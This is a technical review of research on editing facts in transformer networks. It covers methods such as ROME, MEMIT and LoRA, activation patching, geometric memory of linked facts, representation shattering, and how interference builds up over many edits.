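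The obstacle may be the training. Ten different edits to the nested table also needed rank 64, but Iofinova and Alistarh say that this was the rank required for the same success in the same number of steps. Rank 32 might therefore have caught up with more steps. Rank-32 updates could also make the edits, but they generally had to cover several blocks, while a rank-64 update could work on just one.

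Storage does become a limit when there are many more facts to write. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) added up to 20,000 tokens of new information to language models with 8 billion weights. LoRA adapters with higher ranks held more edited facts, and at any given rank, performance fell as the number of edits grew.

The result for one fact doesn't show that editing one fact requires rank 32 either. Iofinova and Alistarh didn't try a lower rank with LoRA, and ROME usually changes a fact with a rank-one update.

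They also measured the rank of the changes made by unrestricted full fine-tuning. They subtracted each matrix before the edit from the same matrix afterwards and decomposed the result into independent directions, ordered by size. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the difference. For one edit it was under 40 out of a possible 256, and it was especially low in the MLP layers. Since one direction can be enough to change a fact, most of the others were probably responses to the rest of the training data.

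The effective rank was much higher for the three larger edits, including the ten identical edits that LoRA could make at rank 32. The difference was largest in the MLP layers' output matrices and in the input matrices of the early blocks. When Iofinova and Alistarh trained fewer blocks, the effective rank of these larger edits fell, in some cases by a factor of ten, and the edits to individual facts still succeeded. They suggest that a network with more weights free to change spreads the edit out and perhaps slightly overfits the sample of facts it was meant to keep. They conclude that the effective rank of full fine-tuning is a poor guide to the rank LoRA needs.

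### Two relations that always agree

In the correlated table, the first and second relations each have two possible objects. A subject that has the first object for one relation also has the first object for the other, and likewise for the second object. Iofinova and Alistarh edited only the first relation and checked whether the second relation changed too.

ROME changed the edited fact every time and its twin 90% of the time. The shared key may explain why the twin usually changed too. If the later layers use the same information to answer both questions, both answers change. In the other 10% of cases, the network gave two answers that had never occurred together in its training data.

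Fine-tuning on one or several facts also usually changed the twins. When a whole relation was edited, higher ranks changed more of the first relation's answers but fewer of the second's, and full fine-tuning left the second relation almost untouched. The information that the edit was meant to remove was therefore still in the network, and anyone who knew that the two relations agreed could recover it by asking about the second. Testing only the first relation would have made full fine-tuning look like the most thorough method.

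The choice of layers also mattered. Fine-tuning the attention layer of the first block or the MLP layer of the last block tended to separate the two relations. For the last MLP layer, a likely reason is that the network has already combined the subject with the relation by then, so training can change the answer to one question without affecting the other.

Iofinova and Alistarh conclude that the network had largely learned the link between the two relations but had not stored it perfectly. Memorising the second relation separately would have taken only one bit per subject, because it has two possible objects.

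### Facts that follow from other facts

On the nested table, edits to one or ten facts again succeeded, but the implied facts almost never changed. If an edit changed Mary's employer to one in another city, the network still gave her old city. Even making the network forget the whole first relation had no effect on the facts that followed from it. Only full fine-tuning came close to making it forget the relation completely, although rank 32 changed 70% of the relation's answers.

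The training text stated directly that Mary lives in Springfield, so the network could store her city separately from her employer. Therefore, this result does not show that the network failed to carry out a chain of reasoning, because it may never have used one.

The number of subjects the network could learn suggests that it stored the implied facts separately instead of working them out. To work them out, it would have needed to store only one extra fact for each of the 400 objects in each of the six relations. Iofinova and Alistarh estimate that these extra facts would take up about 41,000 bits, less than 1% of the information in the basic table. If the network had done this, it should have had room for nearly 120,000 subjects, but it learned only about 80,000.

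A rough calculation comes close to that number if it assumes the network stored the implied answers separately. Six objects, each chosen from 400 possibilities, take about 52 bits per subject, and six implied answers, each chosen from 40, take another 32. The space that held 120,000 subjects in the basic table would then hold about 74,000 here. The same method gives 170,000 to 175,000 subjects for the correlated table, and the network learned 170,000. The three networks differed slightly in accuracy, so the match is approximate, but the results fit separate storage much better than inference.

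Longer training did not help much. Iofinova and Alistarh trained a network on a nested table of the original size for 2,300 passes, five times as many as before. It reached only 85% accuracy on the direct facts and 88% on the implied ones. They leave open whether a larger variety of examples would teach the network to use the link. A fairer test of whether edits spread to implied facts would leave some implied facts out of the training text, so that the network could work them out only by combining two other facts.

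### Which layers to change

Iofinova and Alistarh fine-tuned every combination of the network's six blocks. For one or ten edits to the basic table, fine-tuning a single MLP or attention layer could be enough to make the change and preserve the other facts. The best layers depended on the method and the size of the edit.

| Edit | Method | Choice that best preserved other facts |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Full fine-tuning | As few blocks as possible |
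| Ten facts | Full fine-tuning of MLP layers | First and last blocks |
| Ten facts | Full fine-tuning of attention layers | Last block |
| One or ten facts | LoRA | Attention layers |
| A whole relation | LoRA | All layers, or all MLP layers |

For ROME, it was crucial to edit the first block.

To estimate how much each block mattered in full fine-tuning, Iofinova and Alistarh calculated the correlation between training that block and accuracy on the remaining facts. For one edit, all the correlations were negative, so training each additional block tended to lower accuracy. For ten edits, most were positive, especially for the last block and the MLP layer of the first. Training for ten edits used the same kinds of examples in the same proportions, but ten times as many. A rule based on single edits, such as changing as little of the network as possible, would therefore have been wrong for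 ten.

An edit can work in a layer that never stored the old fact, by adding a signal strong enough to outweigh the old answer. LoRA's success on attention layers is therefore compatible with the view that facts lie mainly in MLP layers. Tan and colleagues found that LoRA stored about 1.5 times as much in MLP layers as in attention layers with the same number of trained weights, so greater storage capacity does not explain the advantage of attention layers.

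### How activation patching works

Trying every combination of layers is impractical in a large model, so researchers would like to find the right layer before they edit. Activation patching, also called causal tracing, is the usual technique. Meng and colleagues used it to choose the layer for ROME. It takes three runs of the network:

1. Clean run: give the network a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the vectors at every layer and position. The answer is "Paris".
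2. Corrupted run: change the subject, for example to "The Colosseum", and record the scores of the possible answers. The highest-scoring answer is now "Rome".
3. Patched run: run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one vector with the one saved at the same layer and position in the clean run. The later layers then continue from the changed vector.

If the answer moves back towards "Paris" in the patched run, the patched-in vector carried information that the network uses to answer. Repeating the third step for each layer and position shows where this information is.

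To measure the effect, let D be the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The restored share is

(D in the patched run − D in the corrupted run) / (D in the clean run − D in the corrupted run)

If D is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the share is 5/10, so patching that one vector restores half of the difference. A share of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means full recovery.

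Meng and colleagues used random noise instead of a swapped subject, and probabilities instead of scores. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on GPT-2 XL. With noise, the peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high as with swapped subjects. They suspect that noise disrupts how the network normally works, because it produces inputs unlike anything in training. They also found that replacing the outputs of several neighbouring layers at once, as Meng and colleagues did for MLP layers, typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the individual layers' effects. They recommend swapped subjects and score differences, both of which Iofinova and Alistarh used.

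A more basic limitation of patching is that it tests vectors, not weights. Restoring the embeddings of all the subject's tokens brings back the whole clean prompt, so the restored share is 1 no matter where the fact is stored. A high share in an early layer may only mean that the vector identifies the subject. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this by restoring a vector while keeping the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then lost its effect, which suggests that the information in those vectors reaches the answer through later MLP layers.

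### What patching found in the small network

Iofinova and Alistarh patched three kinds of vector in each block: the block's input, the attention output and the neuron outputs of the MLP layer. Because each object has two tokens, they chose pairs of prompts whose objects began with the same token and compared the scores for the second token.

The maps for the six relations were almost identical, so the network does not seem to keep different relations in different layers. Iofinova and Alistarh think this may help explain why the network stored, by their estimate, only about 0.65 bits per weight. Among the attention layers, only the first moved the answer back towards the clean one. Among the MLP layers, the first had the largest effect at the subject's position, while the later ones mattered at the end of the prompt, where the network produces the object.

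Patching at the subject's position points to the first block, which was also where ROME worked best. This agreement is weaker support for patching than it seems. Zhang and Nanda note that GPT-2's first MLP layer strongly affects the output whatever the task. If the same is true of this network, the first block would stand out in patching even if it stored few of the facts.

The map was less useful for fine-tuning. Changing the last blocks made the edits just as reliably and preserved more of the other facts, but the patching results didn't identify those blocks as the best choice. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that in GPT-J, patching fails to predict even where ROME works best.

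The two methods probably work best in different blocks because they change the network at different points as it recalls a fact. ROME writes its new value at the subject's last token, so it needs a layer where a change at that token can still affect the answer. Fine-tuning can also act at the end of the prompt, where the vector already reflects both the subject and the relation. A change there can replace one answer without affecting the subject's other facts, even if an earlier layer still stores the old fact.

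## Editing a transformer trained on linked facts

A network that learns a table of independent facts has to store each one separately. But many real facts are linked. If June follows May and July follows June, then July comes two months after May, even if that fact never appears in any text. A network trained on such facts could store the order of the months as a whole, so editing a fact about one month might also alter facts about the others.

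### Two ways to store a ring

A graph is a set of entities and the links between them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues contrast two ways a network could memorise a graph. In both, the network receives an entity u and scores every entity v, and the entities linked to u should score highest.

One way is a lookup table:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

Φ(u) is the embedding of u, and W is the sum of the outer products of the embeddings of all linked pairs, as in a linear associative memory. The embeddings are arbitrary and nearly orthogonal, so W holds all the information about the graph. A pair of entities that never appeared together in training scores close to zero.

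The other way is geometric memory, which in its simplest form needs no separate matrix:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)·Φ(v)

Here the positions of the embeddings hold the information. Linked entities have to lie close together, which also makes the distance between entities that never appeared together meaningful.

Suppose six entities, A to F, form a ring. A lookup table with orthogonal embeddings gives linked pairs a score of 1 and all other pairs a score of 0. A geometric memory can place the entities 60 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, so each pair's score is the cosine of the angle between them.

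| Entity compared with A | Links away | Score in the lookup table | Score in the geometric memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B and F | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C and E | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | 3 | 0 | −1 |

The geometric scores fall steadily with distance along the ring. A scores highest with itself, although it has no link to itself. Trained networks usually learn to suppress this answer.

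To link A to D in the lookup table, we add one outer product to W, and no other pair's score changes. In the geometric memory, we have to move A next to D, which also moves it close to C and E and away from B and F.

### Finding a path the network has never seen

Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a graph called a path-star to test what kind of memory transformers rely on. Thousands of separate paths start from one central entity, and each ends at its own leaf. One of their graphs has 10,000 paths of six entities each, including the shared centre, for a total of about 50,000 entities. The entities are arbitrary tokens, so a leaf's path can't be inferred from its name.

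The network memorised this one graph from examples of single links, which together covered every path. Other examples gave it a leaf and asked for the whole path from the centre to that leaf. These used 75% of the leaves, and the researchers tested the network on the rest. It had therefore seen every link on the test paths, but never a whole test path. Apart from the centre, the test paths shared no entities with the training paths.

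The hardest part is the first step from the centre. Later steps only require following a link, but the first requires choosing among 10,000 entities, and a random guess is right 0.01% of the time. A transformer with 12 blocks reached up to 100% accuracy on the unseen leaves. It also did far better than chance when the path examples trained it only on the first step. Mamba, a type of network without attention, also succeeded.

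A lookup table should make this very hard to learn. Before giving its first answer, the network would have to look up the entity before the leaf, then the one before that, and so on back to the start of the path. On a path of six entities, this takes four lookups in a row. If the network is trained only on whether its final answer is correct, a chain with one wrong lookup scores no better than a chain with four, so the network gets no signal that it is close to the solution. The number of possible chains also grows exponentially with their length.

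This argument is informal, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues have no proof for this task, but they tested it by freezing the embeddings so that the network could not arrange them. The same transformer then failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data.

If all the entities on a path have similar embeddings, the network can replace the chain of lookups with one comparison, by finding the neighbour of the centre that best matches the leaf. The trained embeddings fit this explanation, since leaves were more similar to the first entity on their own path than to the first entities on other paths.

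On these large graphs, the network had to be trained on each link in both directions, as separate examples. With forward links only, it did badly at producing paths in either direction. With backward links only, it could produce some paths from the leaf to the centre, which requires just one lookup at a time, but none from the centre to the leaf. The researchers do not know whether the missing direction weakens the geometry or makes it harder to use. In much smaller graphs, a geometry formed even with links in only one direction.

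Memorising the graph also mattered. When the researchers put a new graph in every prompt, the transformer chose the first step at random, even when the graph had only two paths of five entities. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a network can follow long chains of facts stored in its weights with fairly small embeddings if it writes out each intermediate step. Without those steps, it needs much larger embeddings or a wider MLP layer.

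### Why a geometry forms

Noroozizadeh and colleagues also found the geometry in networks trained only on single links, so it can form without the path examples, which reward the network for encoding which entities share a path. They then trained one of these networks on the first step alone, and it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths before getting worse again.

On small graphs, the researchers froze the embeddings and trained the one layer between input and output, which forced the network to use a lookup table. It still memorised every link, so it had enough space for the table. When the embeddings were free to change, the same kind of network formed a geometry, so lack of space doesn't explain the geometry either.

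Gradient descent doesn't find the geometry more easily, either. With wide embeddings, it found a lookup table for a small graph in two steps but took 100 or more to find a geometry.

In sparse graphs, a list of neighbours and a geometric memory are about equally compact, so a tendency for training to favour compact solutions would not strongly favour either. In a ring of 2,048 entities, for example, naming an entity takes 11 bits, so listing every entity's two neighbours takes about 45,000 bits. A geometric memory can give each entity two coordinates with 1,024 possible values each, which takes about 41,000 bits.

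Training settings affect the outcome. On a small ring, a network that started with small random embeddings formed a geometry without a penalty on large weights. With large starting embeddings and a low learning rate, it learned a pure lookup table. Raising the learning rate or strongly penalizing large weights made the solution more geometric.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues offer a partial explanation they call spectral bias, which is the tendency of training to keep the broad patterns in a graph and filter out the finer ones. For example, the ring of 12 months can be written as a table, A, with a 1 for each pair of neighbouring months and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying A by itself counts the two-step routes between months, and A⁵ counts the five-step routes.

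An eigenvector of A is a pattern of values across the months that A scales by a fixed number, its eigenvalue. The pattern that gives every month the same value has an eigenvalue of 2 but contains no information about their order. The next two patterns have an eigenvalue of about 1.73 and are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of 12 evenly spaced points on a circle. The following pair has an eigenvalue of 1. In A⁵, the circle patterns are about 16 times as strong as this pair, because 1.73⁵ is about 16 and 1⁵ is 1. A network that keeps mainly the circle patterns therefore encodes roughly how far apart any two months are, although its training data contain only single steps.

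The researchers observed this bias in a network whose only weights are its embeddings. They gave the embeddings 100 dimensions, more than the number of entities in the graph, but after training on a ring, the embeddings still used only the two dimensions of the circle. The researchers can describe how this happens but have only a partial proof.

This simple network cannot form an ordinary lookup table, so it does not explain why a transformer, which can form one, learns a geometry. The transformers' embeddings were also less orderly than the simple network's, and the researchers conjecture that transformers combine both kinds of memory. They tested only artificial graphs and fairly small networks, and leave open how far the result extends to natural language.

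### Three rings in one small transformer

Nishi and colleagues studied how an edit affects an arrangement of this kind. They placed the same 2,048 entities on three rings, with a different random order in each ring. Each ring has eight relations, which link each entity to those one, two, three and four steps away in either direction. This makes 24 relations and 49,152 facts in total. The facts constrain one another. For example, if an edit changes which entity comes after entity 5, it should also change which one comes two steps after the entity before 5.

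The training text consists of random walks that alternate between entities and relations. Some steps combine two relations, such as two steps clockwise on one ring and then three anticlockwise on another. The researchers left out some facts that the network could infer from the reverse fact, as well as some combinations of relations.

The transformer had two blocks and embeddings of only 24 numbers, for a total of at most about 115,000 weights. Storing every fact separately would take 11 bits per fact, or about 540,000 bits in total. At the 2 bits per weight that small networks have reached in other memorisation tasks, the transformer could hold only about 230,000 bits, so unlike the networks of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, it probably had no room for a full lookup table. Storing the order of the three rings takes only about 68,000 bits, so the network must have used the structure of the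 data.

The rings were visible in the network's internal vectors. The researchers used Isomap to project the output of the second attention layer, after a prompt with an entity and a relation, into three dimensions. The entities appeared in the order of the ring that the relation referred to. No ring appeared at the entity's own position, where the network had not yet read the relation.

### What one edit costs

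The researchers edited this network with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one MLP layer. They made corrective edits, which fixed a fact the network had learned wrongly, and counterfactual edits, which replaced a correct answer with a false one between one and four steps away on the ring. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rings before editing and the average change in percentage points after an edit.

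| Test | Before editing | Corrective edit | False answer one step away | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts seen in training | 97% | −22 | −2 | −67 | −76 | −77 |
| Inverse facts left out of training | 97% | −22 | −2 | −67 | −76 | −77 |
| Unseen combinations of two relations | 87% | −31 | −6 | −73 | −80 | −80 |

Correcting one fact therefore made the network lose, on average, more than a fifth of the facts it had learned, but the results varied widely. After some corrective edits, the ring was intact and accuracy stayed high, while after others the ring was unrecognisable and accuracy collapsed.

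The damage also spread beyond the edited ring. For each edit, one ring contained the edited fact, a second supplied facts for the editing method to preserve, and the third was not used. After an edit of two steps, recall fell by 67 points on all three rings. Nishi and colleagues attribute such damage to superposition.

The result contrasts sharply with Iofinova and Alistarh's experiments, in which a well-tuned edit to one random fact left accuracy on the rest of the table high. The links between the facts may explain the difference, but so may the size of Nishi and colleagues' network, whose embeddings were about a tenth as wide. Editing a network of the same size trained on unlinked facts would help separate the two explanations.

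### Measuring the distortion

Nishi and colleagues call the loss of the ring "representation shattering". To measure it, they calculate the distance between the vectors of every pair of entities before and after the edit. If D₀ is the table of distances before the edit and D₁ the table afterwards, the distortion is

R = ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose three entities lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, so the distances between them are 1, 3 and 2. If an edit moves the last entity to 2, the distances become 1, 2 and 1. Two distances changed by 1, so R is √2/√14, or about 0.38. If nothing moves, R is zero.

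After ROME's counterfactual edits, the average R on the edited ring was 1.8 for an answer one step away, 21.9 for two steps, 26.2 for three and 27.9 for four. For corrective edits, R correlated strongly with the average loss of accuracy across many edited networks (r² = 0.905), so a straight-line fit accounts for about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss.

R also reflects changes in the ring's size. If every distance doubled, the ring would keep its shape, but R would be 1. Rearranging the entities without changing the overall size of the distances cannot raise R above √2, or about 1.4. If the published values are plain ratios, as the formula implies, an R of 22 means that the distances grew about 22-fold overall. Some of this growth may be harmless, because transformers usually rescale their vectors before the next layer. Nishi and colleagues give no unit, and if the values are percentages,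 the changes are far smaller.

A strong correlation would be likely even if the shape of the ring had no special importance, because the network computes its answers from the same kind of vectors that R compares. Any severe damage to those vectors is likely to raise R and lower accuracy.

### Later editing methods do less damage

Nishi and colleagues repeated the experiment with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, another method that calculates its update from a formula. The next table gives the results for the ring not involved in the edit, with losses of recall in percentage points.

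| Method | Loss, corrective edit | Loss, one step | Loss, two steps | Loss, four steps | R, two steps | R, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.8 | 1.8 | 67.0 | 77.9 | 21.9 | 28.7 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 1.2 | 51.9 | 70.3 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.8 | 0.9 | 47.5 | 66.1 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| PMET | 2.0 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

The later methods made corrective edits much safer, but inserting a false answer only two steps away still caused a loss of at least 43 points. AlphaEdit's loss is surprising because it is designed to leave protected facts unchanged. The network's small size may explain it. If the MLP layer has the usual four neurons for each embedding dimension, each key has only 96 entries, too few to protect all 2,048 entities exactly. By ROME's formula, even the least harmful exact edit would typically cause a total squared change in the layer's outputs for the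 other entities at least 20 times as large as the squared change for the edited one.

Nishi and colleagues conclude that distortion grows with the distance of the edit under every method, but in the three later methods nearly all the growth occurs between one step and two. MEMIT's R rises only from 7.5 to 7.7 between two steps and four, while its loss of recall rises by 18 points. At four steps, ROME's R is almost four times MEMIT's, but its loss of recall is only about eight points greater. R separates mild from severe damage, but it poorly predicts how much a severely damaged network can still recall.

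### Months and cities in pretrained models

To check whether the effect occurs in language models, Nishi and colleagues edited the order of the months in Llama 3 8B Instruct. This model's vectors for the months form a ring in a middle layer. The edits used sentences such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of", for which the right answer is September. Depending on the experiment, the new answer was one, two or three months too early (August, July or June).

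They applied this change to each of the 12 months with gaps of eight, nine and ten months, using MEMIT to make the 36 edits in nine batches of four. They then tested the model on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and let it reason in writing before it answered. As the new answers moved further from the right ones, the model's accuracy fell gradually and the ring of months became more distorted.

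The same edits to a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights also distorted its ring more at greater distances. The researchers could not run the exam questions on this model because it had not been trained to follow instructions.

The Llama experiment is the closest match between the small network and a large one, and it shows that false facts about months can affect answers on other subjects. But measuring this effect took 36 edits, while a single edit produced it in the small network. All 36 edits concerned the same ring, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the distance of the edits and how much from their accumulation.

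Another test used tree-shaped facts, in which cities belong to countries. The researchers used ROME to move 25 European cities to other countries in GPT-2 XL. No clear tree was visible in the model's vectors, so they measured distance directly between the vectors. For each city, they compared an edit to the nearest other country with an edit to the farthest. Edits to the farthest country produced about 15% more distortion on average. This difference is in the expected direction but small compared with the twelvefold rise between one step and two in the small network. The test measured only distortion, so it doesn't show that the more distant edits did more harm to the model's knowledge.

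### Distance or the size of the update?

Nishi and colleagues argue that distant edits do more damage because they distort the ring more. They treat choosing the distance as an approximate intervention on the geometry, and call the result "compelling evidence" of a causal link, but say they "do not claim formal proof".

Editing a fact to a more distant answer may also require a larger change to the weights, which does more damage to every other fact that shares them, whether or not the facts form a ring. Nishi and colleagues did not control for the size of the update.

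Their version of ROME gives some reason to suspect that the size of the edit affects the damage. Its search for the new value takes between 5 and 500 steps and stops once the network gives the new answer. At the learning rate they used, each step changes each entry of the value by roughly 0.001, so a five-step search can change an entry by about 0.005 and a 500-step search by up to about 0.5. If answers one step away usually needed only a few search steps and more distant answers needed hundreds, this alone could produce the sudden jump in damage.

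The loss of recall rose from 2 points to 67 when an answer was moved by two places instead of one, which is hard to explain by distance alone. Neighbours on a ring of 2,048 entities are less than a fifth of a degree apart, so the extra distance is tiny compared with the whole ring. If damage grew in proportion to distance, it would roughly double. A threshold could explain the jump under either account, because the disturbance may exceed the decoding margins of many facts at about the same point.

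The equal damage to all three rings also fits a general disturbance. An edit that moved an entity along one ring should mainly affect that ring, unless the rings overlap so much in the network's 24 dimensions that moving an entity on one always moves it on the others. Nishi and colleagues found that prompts about different rings formed separate clusters, but this doesn't rule out such an overlap.

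The size of an update and the distance of an edit are hard to separate for a single fact. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, measure the disturbance from an edit as the average squared change in the outputs for ordinary keys. They prove that the smallest possible disturbance grows with the square of the required change, but is lower if the edited key points in a direction few others share. The same rule follows from ROME's formula. Two edits of the same distance can therefore cause different amounts of disturbance, and comparing them would show whether disturbance predicts the damage better than distance.

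A more direct test would continue the search for a one-step edit after it had succeeded, until its update was as large as a four-step edit's. If the network then lost most of its other facts, size would be the better explanation. A random rank-one update of the same size would show how much damage occurs without inserting a false fact.

Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the direction of a change also matters. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides each change in a layer's vectors by the amount those vectors normally vary in the same direction. A change of 0.05 is trivial if the normal variation is 10, but if the normal variation is 0.01, the change is five times as large. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest relative changes occurred in directions with little normal variation, and greater distortion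 went with worse results on edited facts, unrelated facts and facts that follow from the edits. Ren and colleagues note that a direction with little normal variation is not necessarily important.

Later work has mostly built on the idea of shattering without testing what causes it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite it as a likely drawback of geometric memory, since the stored facts depend on one another. The ManiEdit method is based on the premise that an edit should preserve the arrangement of a model's vectors. It penalises changes in the directions that ordinary keys use most and, after 500 edits, kept two language models within 1–2% of their original scores on most general tests. The same penalty also limits the size of the update, so this result fits both explanations. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), protecting the strongest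 directions in the weights both limited their growth over long runs of edits and helped to preserve the geometry, which also fits both explanations.

*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) offers some evidence that edits don't generally cause shattering. It tracked several measures of change inside language models as the number of training examples grew, and found that editing changed the models' vectors gradually and locally, without restructuring them as a whole. Those measures don't test whether a particular group of entities, such as the months, keeps its order, so a model could change little overall and still lose one of its rings.

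## How edits disturb other facts, and how the damage accumulates

A well-tuned edit to one fact can leave most of a network's other facts intact, as it did in the tables of random facts. But keeping a model up to date takes many edits, and each one can slightly weaken every other fact that depends on the weights it changes. Researchers first encountered this problem in the late 1980s, when they used small networks as models of human memory.

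### The addition facts that disappeared

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on simple sums. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, describe it as having 28 input, 50 hidden and 24 output units. Each of the two digits had 12 input units, and the other four encoded the operation. A digit switched on three neighbouring units, so consecutive digits shared two units.

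McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the sums that contain a 1, such as 1 + 5 and 7 + 1, until it made no mistakes. They then trained it only on sums that contain a 2. After one pass through the new sums it got 57% of the old ones right, and after two passes 30%. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the figure fell to 1% after about ten passes and zero after 15. McCloskey and Cohen called this failure catastrophic interference. People who learn two lists of word pairs in a row forget the first list much more gradually.

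The way the sums are coded helps explain this. The inputs for 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 each switch on seven units, six of which they share. If these inputs were keys in a linear memory, a plain edit to 2 + 5 would add 86% of its change to the output for 1 + 5, even though the two sums have different answers.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in several related networks. Further learning also did not steadily improve the networks' ability to distinguish studied items from new ones, and sometimes reduced it. None of the changes Ratcliff tried solved either problem.

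The network had not completely lost the old sums, however. Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with 16 sums in each set, and the number of correct old sums fell from 16 to 2.8 in five passes. After 40 passes they retrained the network on the old sums together with a new set containing 3s. Three passes raised accuracy on the old sums from 12.5% to 86.3%. The network relearned them faster than it learned the 3s, although the two sets were equally hard for a fresh network. The weights had therefore kept some of the information, and counting only right answers overstated the loss. French adds that in other cases the forgetting was more severe and relearning was not fast.

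### Mixing old facts with new ones

The forgetting depended on training with the new sums alone. In 1995, researchers tested whether mixing old facts with new ones would prevent it, using a small network that had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. They taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly, but its outputs began to describe all animals, and to some extent plants, as able to swim but not fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the original ones, it learned more slowly and what it had already learned hardly changed.

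Iofinova and Alistarh relied on the same remedy when they fine-tuned their network on new facts.

Other researchers tried to reduce the overlap between the network's internal patterns, for instance by having only a few neurons respond to each input. French reports that this reduced forgetting but made the networks worse at handling new examples, because networks rely on the same overlap to generalise. Training beforehand on a broad sample from a very regular subject area also helped, and in one set of experiments removed the catastrophic interference from later learning. Large language models get far more of this prior training than any network of the 1990s did, so the addition experiment probably exaggerates what one edit would do to them. This reasoning applies less to arbitrary facts, which have no regularity for a network to learn in advance.

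### A run of edits in one matrix

In a linear memory, the effect of many edits follows from the rule for one. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, apply ROME's formula n times in a row. Edit i has the key kᵢ and the new value vᵢ, and has to change the memory's output by

rᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ

where Wᵢ₋₁ is the matrix after the previous edit. After n edits, the output for any other stored key k has changed by

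p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ, with pᵢ = kᵢᵀC⁻¹k / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

This sum is the interference term. Each p is the overlap that determines how much a single edit affects other facts. For a fact that was itself edited, only later edits add to the sum, so the oldest edits are disturbed most.

Hu and colleagues then split C⁻¹ into two equal factors, C^(−1/2), and apply one to each key:

pᵢ = (C^(−1/2)kᵢ)·(C^(−1/2)k) / |C^(−1/2)kᵢ|²

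Multiplying by C^(−1/2) is called whitening. It stretches some directions and shrinks others so that the keys as a group are spread evenly. If all the whitened keys are orthogonal, every p is zero and no edit disturbs any other fact.

Whitening can remove the overlap between two keys in two dimensions, as ROME's formula did in the earlier example, but it cannot make more keys orthogonal than there are dimensions. A memory with more keys than dimensions therefore always has some interference.

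### Slow fading and sudden failure

Hu and colleagues state that the interference grows in proportion to the number of edits and tends towards infinity. This would be true if all the interference terms pointed the same way. If their signs and directions are random, they partly cancel, and the sum of n terms of equal size is typically only √n times the size of one term.

Overwriting also limits how much the disturbance grows, because each rᵢ subtracts the memory's current output for the edited key, including the disturbance from earlier edits. Suppose the keys are random with 256 entries, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the new values are as long as the old ones. Each edit then removes, on average, 1/256 of the original output for any other key and adds a little of the new value. The disturbance eventually levels off, but only once the old facts are gone. The original output shrinks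 to 68% of its strength after 100 edits, 37% after 256 and 2% after 1,000.

Answers are lost more abruptly than the outputs fade, because the memory still answers correctly until the right answer's score falls below the highest wrong score. For a memory that starts without cross-talk and chooses among 4,000 possible answers, a rough calculation suggests that nearly all the old facts survive 200 edits, about half are lost after 350 to 400, and almost none survive 700. A test that stopped at 200 edits would therefore show almost no damage. Edited facts fade at the same rate as the old ones, so the memory ends up holding only the last few hundred edits.

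### How much real facts overlap

Hu and colleagues measured p in 11 language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. They took 128 subjects from CounterFact and calculated p for every pair in every layer. Some pairs overlapped in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero and their average was about zero, but a few were very large.

Large overlaps matter most for editing. In the first layer of four models, the key for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky overlapped with the key for the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky by more than 0.95. If an edit there changes Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model gives French for Bukovsky too. Hu and colleagues also found an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Both names in each pair probably end in the same token. The key comes from that token, and in the first layer the network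 has done little to combine it with the rest of the name. Hu and colleagues attribute such overlaps to a close relation between the facts, but the shared token is a simpler explanation, and Windows and Mac OS X come from different companies.

Within each family of models, the larger ones appeared to have less overlap. Hu and colleagues measured this by the kurtosis of the overlaps, which is high if most values lie near the centre and a few lie far out. Kurtosis describes the shape of a distribution, not its width, so multiplying every overlap by ten would leave it unchanged, even though each edit would then do ten times as much damage to other facts. The maps of individual overlaps also look cleaner for larger models, which is better evidence for the trend.

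These measurements confirm that the keys in real models are not orthogonal, which the explanation requires. They do not establish Hu and colleagues' conclusion that overlap is the "fundamental reason" long runs of edits fail. That would require testing whether the facts with the largest accumulated overlap are lost first.

### Keys that resemble one another

The calculation of fading assumed random keys, but related facts tend to have similar keys. Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *TANSAR*, worked out what similarity does to a plain sum of outer products. If the n keys and values have length 1 and the values are random, the cross-talk in a lookup has an average squared length of

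(n − 1) × m

where m is the mean squared overlap between two different keys. For random keys m is 1/d. Whatever the keys are, the squared overlaps of all pairs, counting each key with itself, add up to at least n²/d, so the average cross-talk cannot fall below n/d − 1.

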